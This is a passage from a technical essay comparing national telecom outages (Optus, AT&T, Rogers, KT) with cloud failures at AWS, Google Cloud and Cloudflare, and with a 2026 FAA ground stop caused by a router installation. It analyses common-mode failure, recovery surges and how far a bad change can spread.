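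Cisco, the American manufacturer of the routers, had supplied the limit as a default setting. All 90 routers had much the same limit and received much the same information, so they disconnected together. Each would have disconnected even if another had stayed connected, which makes this a pure case of common-mode failure. In principle, setting different limits on different routers would have made the failure more gradual, because those with the lowest limits would have disconnected first.

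Optus had several layers of backup, including separate exchanges meant to confine a failure to one group of customers. All of them depended on the provider edge routers, as iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports. Optus had recently rehearsed losing the routers in whole states but had no plan for a nationwide outage, according to Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan* (2023). Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the chief executive, told senators that the network team had not known about the self-isolation setting, which makes it unlikely that a rehearsal would have covered it.

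About 10.2 million subscribers lost service. Trains in Melbourne stopped for an hour because drivers could not talk to the control centre. About half of the payment terminals that used Optus could not switch to another provider.

iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* describes roughly six hours in which engineers pursued six theories. They suspected their own overnight work and reversed it, which changed nothing. They also looked into an attack, a fault in authentication and problems at suppliers. The useful clue was a set of alerts showing that the number of BGP routes had passed a threshold. At 10:21 a.m. engineers found that resetting the routing connections brought service back.

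They then had to reset or restart more than 100 devices at 14 sites, some of them in person. Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m., about 12 hours after it began.

The companies described the cause differently. Optus first described routing changes after a software upgrade on an international network, and a spokesperson reportedly said Singtel's exchange was responsible. Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause. Optus then agreed, calling the upgrade the trigger and its own routers the root cause, though it stressed that Cisco had chosen the default limits. Cisco answered that the routers had "performed as configured".

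These statements are mostly compatible, but they leave out Optus' responsibility. Exchanges upgrade their software regularly, and any similar change in routes might have caused the same shutdown. Optus had accepted a default setting without knowing what it did, and iTnews noted that the company did not explain why it used the setting or whether it could have changed it. Lambo Kanagaratnam, who ran the network, acknowledged that Optus should have had defences against changes on a partner's network.

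### When every phone returns at once

When many phones try to register at once, the surge can prolong an outage for hours after engineers have repaired the original fault. This happens because operators buy only enough equipment for an ordinary day, when phones register at different times.

If N phones need to register and the network can complete C registrations per second, recovery takes at least N/C seconds. AT&T had 125 million devices to reconnect. At a hypothetical capacity of 10,000 registrations per second, that would have taken at least 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

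Failed attempts make the wait longer. A phone that gets no answer tries again, and the network spends part of its capacity on attempts that it will never complete. If a fraction f of the capacity is wasted in this way, the time rises to

T = N / (C × (1 − f))

With half the capacity wasted, AT&T's recovery in this example would take about seven hours. As f approaches one, the network runs at full capacity but reconnects almost no one.

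AT&T had removed the cause by about 5 a.m., but recovery was slow. It reconnected FirstNet, its service for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, before its other customers. Most subscribers were back by early morning, but congestion kept many others out. Engineers blocked access to some overloaded systems and restarted others. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some calls kept failing for several more hours.

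Protect mode had made this recovery harder by disconnecting every device at once. The FCC criticised AT&T for designing its network to enter protect mode without preparing for what would happen when the network left it. More registration capacity would have shortened the outage, but an operator has to pay for that capacity all year and may use it fully only once in several years.

A cheaper remedy is to limit how many phones may try to register at once. Rogers had learned this from an outage in April 2021. In 2022 it throttled its mobility management entities, the machines in the packet core that keep track of phones, and removed the restriction once every region looked healthy. Optus also brought mobile traffic back gradually to avoid a surge.

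Throttling keeps f low because turning a phone away early uses much less capacity than half-completing its registration. It does not increase C. Xona Partners credited it with a smoother recovery at Rogers. It is unclear how much time throttling saved, because engineers were also repairing the core during the roughly 12 hours Rogers needed to restore full service after finding the cause.

### Comparing the two mechanisms

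In every case for which investigators published a time, the failure was national before engineers could reasonably have intervened.

| Outage | Time to become national | Time to find the cause or reverse the change | Total duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT, 2021 | under 1 minute | about 28 minutes | 89 minutes |
| Rogers, 2022 | 15 minutes | about 14 hours | about 26 hours |
| Optus, 2023 | not published | about 6 hours | about 12 hours |
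| AT&T, 2024 | 3 minutes | about 2 hours | at least 12 hours |

Only a safeguard already in place could have kept these failures small. Rogers and KT had none that worked against a flood of routes, so the routing protocol, working as designed, spread the error to every router. At Optus and AT&T, safeguards detected something abnormal and acted on it, but they acted everywhere and so became the shared cause of failure.

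Xona Partners advised all operators to put overload limits on their routers, because Rogers had lacked them. But Optus had such limits, and they disconnected its network. An operator that followed the advice carelessly could prevent an outage like Rogers's but cause a national outage like the one at Optus.

How far a failure spreads depends partly on where the limit is placed. If a distribution router at Rogers had limited the number of routes it passed into OSPF, the excess would have stopped there. A limit where Optus received routes from Singtel might have disconnected only one international link. Once the same routes reached 90 routers inside the network, each router met the same condition for disconnecting. AT&T also lacked a control close to the error, so the first safeguard to react covered the whole country.

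The effect of a limit also depends on how the router responds when it is reached. The router can raise an alarm, ignore the surplus routes or disconnect. Ignoring the surplus may leave some destinations unreachable, because the router can't always distinguish good routes from bad ones, but other traffic can continue. The public version of Xona Partners' study does not reveal which response Rogers chose for its new limits.

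When a single router receives more information than it can handle, disconnecting it is often the right choice, because this protects the rest of the network and its backup takes over. The same choice is disastrous when the backup receives the same information and follows the same rule, because both disconnect. At Optus, the route count on one router in such a pair didn't show whether the other was about to disconnect as well.

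Four outages are too few to show which mechanism does more harm. Optus and AT&T recovered sooner than Rogers, perhaps because their equipment shut down in an orderly way instead of crashing, but Rogers also had the worst problems with access and diagnosis. KT recovered fastest without any protective shutdown. Its engineers identified the error in less than half an hour and isolated the router that caused it.

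Faults in protective automation may be the harder kind to find in advance. Engineers can test a route limit on one router, and the test passes if the router disconnects when it should. To find the fault that stopped Optus, they would have had to send the same excess of routes to every router in a realistic copy of the network and count how many stayed connected.

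## When software makes the change without a person

People doing maintenance set off all four national telephone outages. In 2025, AWS, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, which run much of the Internet's shared infrastructure, had outages in which software produced the harmful data, or delivered it everywhere, without anyone approving that step. No AI agent was involved, but the programs at AWS and Cloudflare did roughly the job an operator would want to give one, continually working out new settings for a large system and applying them.

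### An empty address record at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and software from groups of data centres that it calls regions. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to its DynamoDB database in the Northern Virginia region, and the effects lasted until the next afternoon. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected companies. The messenger Signal failed for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

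Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the addresses of load balancers, machines that distribute requests among servers. People could not keep DynamoDB's DNS records up to date by hand. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, there are hundreds of thousands of them, and they have to change whenever hardware fails or new capacity is added.

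AWS divides the work between two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan listing which ones to use and each one's share of traffic. Three DNS Enactors apply the plans, running independently in separate parts of the region so that updates continue if one site is lost. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the addresses one by one, retrying when another Enactor is updating the same address.

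That night one Enactor was unusually slow, for reasons AWS has not explained. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts applying it | | 99 |
| Keeps retrying other addresses | Applies plan 120 to every address | 120 |
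| Reaches the main address and writes plan 100 over plan 120 | Starts a clean-up of old plans | 100 |
| | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

When the clean-up deleted the plan, it also removed every address from the record. After that, programs that looked up DynamoDB got no answer, although the fault had not affected the database itself.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor wrote the record. A standard remedy is to compare the plans again in the same step that writes the record. The clean-up also needed to check whether a plan was in use, because it judged plans only by their age. Without the clean-up, the mistake would probably have done little harm, because the old addresses had worked not long before and a later update would have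 replaced them.

The spare Enactors made this failure possible, because a single Enactor would have had no other to race against. In the beta-factor model, by contrast, an extra unit is at worst useless. The three Enactors ran on separate hardware at separate sites, but all wrote to the same records.

People had to repair the system because the deletion left it in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. Engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. The Planner and the Enactors were conventional programs, unlike Kiro, an AI agent whose role in a different AWS incident the company disputes.

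Most of the outage was still to come. EC2, which rents out virtual computers, manages its physical servers through leases that a control program has to keep renewing using DynamoDB. Virtual computers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server whose lease had run out. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expiry added another attempt to the queue. This was another form of registration surge, with the wasted fraction f close to one. AWS had no procedure for it. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the control machines, and the leases were restored at 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

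Later that morning a safeguard made matters worse, much as one had at Optus. Automatic health checks began testing new servers that had not yet received their network settings. Healthy equipment failed the checks, so the software took it out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off part of this automation, and the healthy equipment returned to service. AWS has promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose this way.

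### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Google Cloud's regions have separate machines, but on 12 June 2025 one policy record crashed the same program in all of them. The program, Service Control, checks that whoever sends a request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within a quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own policy database, but because quotas apply worldwide, a change to one database reaches the others almost instantly.

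Google's final report, which a customer copied into Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to 29 May, when Google added a feature for extra quota checks. Google installed it region by region without problems, because the faulty code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did during the rollout. Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy of that kind appeared with some fields mistakenly left blank. Within seconds, every region had a copy. Service Control tried to read a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again on the same record.

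For this fault β was close to one, because every region had the same code and received the same data.

Google had built an off switch into the new feature. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched the feature off everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all depended on, because Google had not programmed them to wait a random interval before retrying. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

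A person, rather than software, may have created the bad policy that started the outage. In a preliminary report the next day, Google (2025) blamed an "invalid automated quota update". In the final version, Google dropped the word "automated", did not identify who or what inserted the policy, and mentioned that it had frozen "manual policy pushes" after the outage. But software certainly copied the policy to every region automatically, which made the outage global.

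Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", which means letting requests through when a check fails. This is suitable for quota checks, where the worst result is that some customers use more than their share, but it would be dangerous for permission checks, because outsiders could get in. Google also plans to separate the program's functions, which would let it handle the two kinds of check differently.

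Any check that many services share carries this risk. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter for all of Google's Gemini models, and customers of every Gemini model on its Vertex AI platform got errors for almost two hours (Google Cloud, 2026).

### A file that outgrew its limit at Cloudflare

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model depends on a file of "features", the traits it uses to tell bots from people. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, a database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and software sent it to every machine in the network.

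At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a query that listed a table's columns without specifying the database. Before the change, accounts could see the columns in only one database. The new permissions let them see the same table in a second database, so the query returned duplicates and the file grew.

The software that relays traffic had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. Its programmers had not planned for a file over the limit, so the software crashed when one arrived, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The file must have more than tripled to go from about 60 features to over 200, though Cloudflare says it doubled.

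The errors came and went, which misled the engineers. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster a piece at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated piece. The whole network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and then failed again. Internal errors seldom behave like that, and after a recent run of very large attacks, staff suspected another. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers took this as further evidence of an attack.

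They also spent time on a storage service that seemed to be causing the trouble but was only affected by it. They decided to focus on restoring an older file more than two hours after the first errors. Engineers then stopped the production of new files, put a good one into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the relay software. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30.

The database update was itself rolled out in stages, but this did not protect the network, because any updated part of the database could generate a file that went to every machine. Staging a change limits the harm only if its effects stay in the part of the system that has received it.

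Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its relay software at the time. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept relaying traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites with rules against bots therefore turned away real people, and websites without such rules were unaffected. At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by moving two important services back to the old version. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the versions did not fail independently, but having both was still better than having only the new one.

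### Strict checks for code, few for data

These programs were all carrying out their normal operations. The Enactors applied plans and deleted old ones, Google's databases copied a policy, and Cloudflare's query returned every column it had permission to see. AWS and Google both admit to defects in their code, but the programs' otherwise normal behavior helps explain why testing missed them. An Enactor tested alone would have passed, because the AWS fault required two Enactors and an unlucky delay.

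Google and Cloudflare had strict procedures for releasing code and much looser ones for data. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new version of the company's software goes first to employees, then to non-paying customers and then to a growing share of the rest, and the system withdraws it automatically if something looks wrong. A configuration change skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds. Google likewise installed its code region by region but then copied the policy that activated it to every region at once. In October 2025, a faulty configuration change also disrupted Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service for delivering websites, for nearly nine hours (InfoQ, 2025). CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which crashed Windows computers around the world, also consisted of configuration data.

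Configuration data determine which parts of a program run, so changing them can cause failures even in a program that has passed its tests. This risk can be easy to overlook because the code stays the same. Google's new code went unused for two weeks, and no rollout could have shown it to be safe without a policy that used it.

Some data, such as rules against a new attack, is worth sending quickly, but Cloudflare concluded after its outage that near-instant delivery was "rarely necessary". On 5 December 2025, before it had changed its system, it rushed out a setting in response to a newly discovered security flaw and cut off 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026 Cloudflare was sending out most configuration changes gradually, and its software now keeps the last good file if it cannot read a new one.

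The AWS outage fits this pattern less well. Its bad record was confined to the Northern Virginia region, though some log-ins elsewhere relied on that region and also failed. Sending the plans out more slowly might not have helped, because a long delay was part of the cause.

In all three outages, the software trusted data from inside the company. Cloudflare has promised to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks input from customers. A simple rule against leaving a major service with no addresses might have prevented the AWS outage. AWS's customer support site had a related weakness. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account data system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system responded incorrectly, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

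A backup controller doesn't help if it relies on the same bad data as the active one. On 20 October 2026 a Google data centre in London lost its mains supply, and neither the active controller nor the standby started the generators. Staff had disconnected one of the two power feeds for repairs, but the sensors were on the supply side of the open switch and still detected voltage. Google Cloud found that both controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so both registered the supply as healthy. Staff then tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the system blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries ran out before staff could finish switching by hand.

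### Automating a dangerous task

After its outages in 2025, Cloudflare set out to replace risky manual work with automation. One such task was removing blocks of Internet addresses that customers had brought to its network and no longer wanted there. In February 2026, the new program for this task began removing blocks that customers were still using.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the error to a single request. The program was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selects them empty. The server treated the empty value as no restriction and returned every block, and the program started deleting them. Cloudflare's engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not the program running by itself.

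The program worked through the list gradually, and when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in about two and a half more hours, so the slow pace helped only because somebody noticed in time. Restoring everything took until 11:03 p.m. UTC, about five hours after the first withdrawals. Cloudflare now plans an automatic cut-off that would stop changes that are too fast or too broad, even if nobody has worked out the cause.

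Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that work meant to improve reliability helped cause this outage. Hochstein also argues that cleaning up is always dangerous because people are seldom completely sure that something is no longer in use, although leaving it in place is also risky. Other outages support the point about cleaning up: at AWS a clean-up emptied the address record, and at Rogers staff deleted the filter while tidying a configuration.

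Cloudflare had a similar accident in Miami on 22 January 2026. Its automation removed an obsolete list of addresses from a router's rules for announcing routes to other networks. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that without the list, the rules matched every internal route for IPv6, the newer version of Internet addressing. The router then announced all of those routes to its neighbours. Traffic that belonged elsewhere flowed into Miami and congested the link to Atlanta. A network operator reversed the change by hand after 25 minutes and paused the automation.

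The mistake was similar to the one at Rogers, but it did much less damage, partly because the automation ran on only one router. Involving only one router does not always limit the damage, since KT's national outage also began at a single router. The surplus routes in Miami went out to other networks, while those in Busan went into the protocol that KT's own routers depended on.

### How far the comparison with telephone networks goes

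Errors spread in much the same way whether software or a person makes the change. A routing protocol delivers data to every router without a staged rollout, and KT's bad routes covered South Korea in less than a minute. Optus and Cloudflare had the same kind of weakness, in that many machines with the same limit received the same excessive data. Recovery is also similar, as leases at AWS and phones at AT&T both overwhelmed the systems that had to readmit them.

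The cloud failures were easier to repair. AWS, Google and Cloudflare could correct the bad data remotely, while Rogers and Optus had to send technicians to the equipment. The core of each cloud repair took three hours or less, although Cloudflare admits that its own security systems slowed its staff. The cloud companies had also written most of the software that failed and could change it themselves, whereas the limit at Optus was a Cisco default.

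Cloud users often have more to fall back on than mobile customers do. Some AWS customers kept copies of their databases in other regions and could still reach them, and virtual machines and video streams that were already running kept working through Google's outage. Most people have only one mobile operator. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that when Verizon's network failed in the United States on 14 January 2026, customers reported phones stuck in SOS mode, and Washington, D.C., warned that some might have trouble reaching 911.

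The comparison is weakest for races like the one at AWS, which need at least two programs that can change the same thing. None of the four national telephone outages involved a race. An operator that let several AI agents change the same routers would make such races possible. The number of pairs that could interfere with each other also grows faster than the number of agents. The three programs at AWS formed 3 pairs, but 20 would form 190.

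## Limiting the blast radius

Operators cannot prevent every bad change by a person or program, so engineers also try to limit the damage each one can do. The blast radius of a bad change is the share of users or sites it can harm before someone stops it.

This share depends on how quickly someone reacts. In February 2026, a faulty deletion program at Cloudflare had withdrawn about 26% of the address blocks on its list when an engineer stopped it. It would have withdrawn 100% if nobody had noticed. Planning for 100% is safer, because an operator can't know in advance how soon someone will notice.

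Engineers can measure the reach of a change by counting the devices they alter, but they have to measure the reach of its effects by counting the users or sites that lose service, and the two counts can differ greatly.

| Outage | Equipment altered | Where the effects reached |
|---|---|---|
| KT, 2021 | One router in Busan | Internet service throughout South Korea |
| Optus, 2023 | None of Optus's own | About 90 routers and 10.2 million subscribers |
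| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Part of one database cluster | Machines throughout the network |
| Cloudflare, January 2026 | One router in Miami | Mainly traffic passing through Miami |

Engineers can easily limit how many devices they alter, since they choose which ones to work on. How far the effects spread depends on what those devices send to the rest of the network.

### What each limit stops

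The most thorough way to limit the blast radius is to divide a system into independent regions. Each region has its own machines, databases and control software, and it should keep working even if engineers cut its links to all the others. Cloud companies also use cells, which divide customers by account instead of by place. If a company has 20 equal cells and one cell's database crashes, 5% of customers lose service.

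Regions and cells stop crashes, overloads and corrupted data from spreading, as long as they are independent. Google Cloud's regions had separate machines, but all the regions received the same faulty policy within seconds. Cells have a similar weakness, because a shared program has to send each customer to the right cell. Designers usually keep that program as simple as they can and rarely change it.

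Limiting an engineer's permissions to one region keeps a mistaken command from changing equipment elsewhere. Suppose an engineer means to restart one router but leaves its name blank, and the software takes the blank to mean every router. If the engineer's login works in only one region, routers elsewhere will reject the command. Cloudflare's program made this kind of error in February 2026 when it requested a list with an empty filter. But permissions limit only which equipment a command can change, not how far the effects spread. At KT, permission to alter a single router in Busan would have been enough to cause the national outage.

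Caps on accepted routes work on the effects. A cap in the right place would have stopped the flood of routes at Rogers, whereas the preset limits at Optus made 90 routers disconnect together. Engineers can also cap the rate of messages. A common method gives each sender an allowance of B messages, which refills at r messages per second. Every message uses up one unit, and the receiver ignores messages that arrive when the allowance is empty. In t seconds, the receiver therefore accepts at most

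B + r × t

messages from that sender. With an allowance of 50 and a refill rate of 10 per second, a faulty device that sends 1,000 messages in five seconds gets 100 of them through. In the next five seconds it gets only 50 through.

Choosing the caps is the hard part. A cap that is too low will block healthy devices when they all reconnect after a power cut, and one that is too high will not protect old equipment. A cap on each sender also does little against many senders at once. If 100 devices each send 10 messages a second, the total is 1,000 a second, five times the rate of the faulty device in the example. Central equipment also needs a cap on the total, but once traffic reaches that cap, healthy senders lose messages along with faulty ones.

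Separate cores for mobile and fixed service divide a network by service instead of by place. A failure in the mobile core may still reach every mobile customer in the country, but they can use messaging apps over their home Internet. Rogers chose this design after its 2022 outage. It works only if each service can carry the people who switch to it. During KT's 2021 Internet outage, its separate telephone network had trouble handling the extra traffic from Internet users.

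Finally, devices can keep their last good settings when the controller fails, so the service continues even though no new changes can be made. Engineers call this failing static. For example, a router that loses contact with its controller keeps forwarding traffic using its existing table, and a server that receives an unreadable configuration file keeps using the previous one.

However, old settings gradually become wrong. If a cable breaks while the controller is down, a router may keep sending traffic towards the break. Settings that expire are a bigger problem because the device can't use them after that, as happened with AWS's server leases. Failing static also doesn't help when a working controller distributes a setting that is valid but wrong. When Telstra's machines received the year 2006, nothing triggered a fallback to older settings, because the date arrived in the proper form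 from a trusted source.

### Twenty regions and one shared part

Suppose a country's network has 20 equal regions. If a faulty change stays in one region, it costs 5% of what a national outage would cost. Now suppose that one fault in ten reaches every region through something they share, such as a routing protocol or a policy database. The expected cost of a fault is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

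of a national outage. This is nearly three times the 5% that an engineer would expect from looking at the regions alone. Confined faults contribute 4.5 percentage points and escaped faults contribute 10, so about 69% of the expected cost comes from the shared part.

With n regions and a fraction s of faults that escape, the formula is

expected cost = (1 − s)/n + s

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same.

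| Regions | Faults that escape | Expected cost, as a share of a national outage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 40 | 10% | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 1% | 6.0% |

Halving the number of escapes helps more than dividing the country into a thousand regions. The fraction s has much the same effect here as β has for a pair of backup units, and it is just as hard to measure, because an operator may see only one or two escapes in a decade.

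The calculation treats 20 regional outages as equal to one national outage. A national outage is probably worse, because no unaffected region can lend engineers or carry some of the traffic. If so, the calculation understates both the value of dividing the system into regions and the harm done when a failure spreads beyond its region.

The case for dividing the network assumes that doing so does not create more faults. Suppose staff have a 1% chance of making a mistake each time they carry out a change. If they make the change once for the whole country, the expected cost is 1% of the cost of a national outage. If they repeat the work by hand in 20 regions, they have 20 chances to make a mistake. With a regional outage costing 14.5% as much as a national one, the expected cost rises to 20 × 1% × 14.5%, or 2.9%. Regions save money when the fault is in the design of the change, because engineers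 can discover it in one region and stop. They do not reduce the total harm from new mistakes that staff make each time they repeat the work. A script can prevent many of those mistakes, but if every region uses the same script, a fault in it can affect them all.

### One small site and 17 control centres

The American ground stop of 13 November 2026 is a severe test of these ideas because work at one remote site set it off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, directs high-altitude aircraft from 22 en route centres. These centres receive radar and radio signals over a network that the contractor L3Harris owns and manages, according to Burke (2026) in *L3Harris Technologies*.

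L3Harris is moving this network from copper lines to fibre. It had completed 3,700 conversions, with 1,500 left. It is also replacing Cisco routers made between 2001 and 2006 with equipment from Juniper, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Parts of the network still use time-division multiplexing, an old method that gives each circuit a fixed, repeating slot on a shared line.

One of the new devices was for a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the account that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a House committee on 1 December. L3Harris tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. A technician returned on 13 November and again had trouble. The primary fibre line had a fault the technician didn't know about, and the device couldn't configure itself properly. The technician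 "ultimately forced it through". According to Bedford, this set off a flood of signals that travelled over a backup copper line and spread across the network.

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres had intermittent radar and communications, at times on both their primary and backup lines. The FAA stopped nearly all departures as a precaution and did not let traffic resume until 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

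Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that, according to the FAA, the network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern router can handle far more, but the flood destabilised the older equipment. The FAA's early findings pointed to El Dorado and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

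The FAA then switched off the responsible function on more than 60 other Juniper devices and paused further installations. It counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later gave a figure of more than 18,000 over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026).

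The change could hardly have been narrower in scope. If its effects had stayed within one centre, they would have touched about 5% of the en route system, as in the example of 20 regions. Instead they reached 77% of the centres. Each centre had its own staff and airspace, but they all depended on L3Harris's network. Backup lines did not help because the flood could reach them too, and according to Bedford, it began on one.

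The FAA's decision to stop departures extended the effects to the five centres that were still working normally. AT&T's protect mode also turned a partial failure into a complete one, but the FAA had a stronger reason. Flights from a healthy centre's area often have to cross an affected one, and controllers need reliable radar to keep aircraft apart. Stopping departures delays passengers but keeps them safe on the ground.

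L3Harris was doing the work on a Friday afternoon. The FAA said that maintenance at major facilities usually takes place at night, but that this was a routine replacement at a remote one (Burke and Narcisi, 2026, *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers*). Timing the work by the size of the site ignored how far the effects of the change could spread. The FAA has since promised to reconsider when it does such work.

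As at Rogers, earlier successes probably made the job look safer than it was. The government says that 68 similar devices had caused no problems, but a fault that appears in one installation out of 50 has about a 25% chance of not appearing in any of 68.

The recovery suggests that a cap on messages could have kept the flood small. L3Harris ended the flood by blocking two sites, and a cap where each site joins the network would have done part of that automatically, within seconds. The cap would have had to count the right kind of message and ignore the surplus without cutting off the site's radar or radio. L3Harris has not explained why the flood spread to centres across the country, as Hanson notes, so the network may have had similar protection that failed.

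Switching off the function on the other devices made the same flood less likely to recur, but it did not limit how far a different one could spread. Bedford told the House committee that the FAA was searching the network for other design problems. The precaution also meant changing more than 60 devices in quick succession. It may well have been the right choice, but if it had gone wrong, it could have done far more harm than the work on one device in El Dorado.

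### Competing explanations of the flood

L3Harris (2026) published its explanation on 30 November, the evening before Bedford testified. The company blames an "incompatibility between two different types of network routers", made worse by a recent change of one circuit from copper to fibre. It says it has taken immediate measures to prevent a repeat and has asked the router manufacturer, which it does not name, to modify its software.

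HPE denies that its product failed. It told Burke that the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that L3Harris had asked a different manufacturer for new software. This suggests it was Cisco, whose older routers the new devices had to work with, but Cisco has not commented. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, also objected to the word "router", describing the device as a simple bridge that carries old-style circuits over a modern network.

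On the same day, Bedford described the failure as both a "bad installation", which puts most of the blame on the technician and L3Harris, and a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements coincided. The FAA's analysis is still preliminary.

Duffy was harsher on the contractor before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that he blamed inadequate network monitoring and a wrong configuration in El Dorado that had created a data loop. He admitted that the FAA had not supervised L3Harris as closely as it should have. The Department of Transportation then asked its inspector general to investigate the company's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation.

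Much of what the parties say is compatible. A source told Burke and Narcisi that a broadcasting feature on the new device should have been off because the device was communicating with 20-year-old Cisco routers. If so, L3Harris chose the settings, the device followed them, and the older routers could not cope with the result. Each party would be describing a different part of the same failure. After the Optus outage, Cisco had taken a position similar to HPE's.

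Bedford's "design flaw", in which several conditions had to coincide, fits the facts better than a bad installation or the broadcasting feature alone. L3Harris had to block Amarillo as well as El Dorado before the network stabilised, and MPR News reports that a device installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also misbehaved. If that was the Amarillo device, one technician's decision on 13 November can't account for the whole flood. The broadcasting feature alone can't account for it either, because the FAA found the same function on more than 60 devices that had caused no trouble.

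The network's logs could settle some of this, such as which site began to flood first. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had refused to hand them over, adding, "I can't get the logs because they own it." L3Harris disputes that it withheld its network test logs. The FAA has also been unable to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times. It is too early to divide the blame firmly until investigators have the logs and the interview.

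The flood continued until someone blocked its sources, so faster detection would have shortened the ground stop, but the flood might still have reached the same 17 centres first. Duffy said that L3Harris had "wholly insufficient" equipment for monitoring the network. The FAA plans to bring in another company to monitor L3Harris, which has promised to invest in better detection.

In 2009 a technician from Harris, one of the two companies that later formed L3Harris, misconfigured a router, which delayed 820 flights. The FAA responded with procedures for introducing design changes safely. "I don't think those have been effective," Bedford told the committee, according to WOND Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).

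### What isolation costs

The most obvious cost of dividing a system into regions is duplicated equipment. If two equal regions must each be able to take over from the other, each needs twice the capacity it normally uses. With 20 equal regions, the other 19 can share the load of a failed one, so each needs only about 5% extra. But regions that can take over from one another have to exchange customer records and traffic, and faults can spread through these connections. An operator can avoid the connections by keeping complete spare equipment inside every region, but this costs much more.

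Small regions also use their capacity less efficiently. In one large network, a city in its busy hour can often use capacity that is idle elsewhere. If 20 regions can't share capacity, each has to buy enough for its own peak. If demand varies randomly and independently, the total reserve has to be about √20, or 4.5, times as large as in a single network. This may not matter much for ordinary calls among millions of people, where the reserve is small, but it matters more for expensive central systems that serve few requests at a time.

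A less obvious drawback of changing one region at a time is that neighbouring regions run different software versions for a while, and those versions have to work together. Two versions make one pair to test, but five make ten. Operators may also keep old equipment for years because replacing everything at once would be too dangerous.

The FAA had completed about 71% of its network's planned conversions from copper to fibre, and old Cisco routers were running alongside new Juniper devices. Converting sites one by one limited how much each change could affect, but it also meant the two kinds of equipment had to work together for longer. If L3Harris is right about the incompatibility, gradual replacement helped create the conditions for the flood. Replacing thousands of sites in one night would still have been far more dangerous. A better precaution would have been to test old and new equipment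 together, including with a faulty line. L3Harris says it had done years of exhaustive testing, but that testing missed the incompatibility.

Isolation is hardest to defend for security fixes. Suppose engineers repair one of the 20 regions each day. The last region remains vulnerable for 20 days, and the average region for 10.5. Total exposure is 210 region-days, compared with 20 if engineers repaired every region on the first day.

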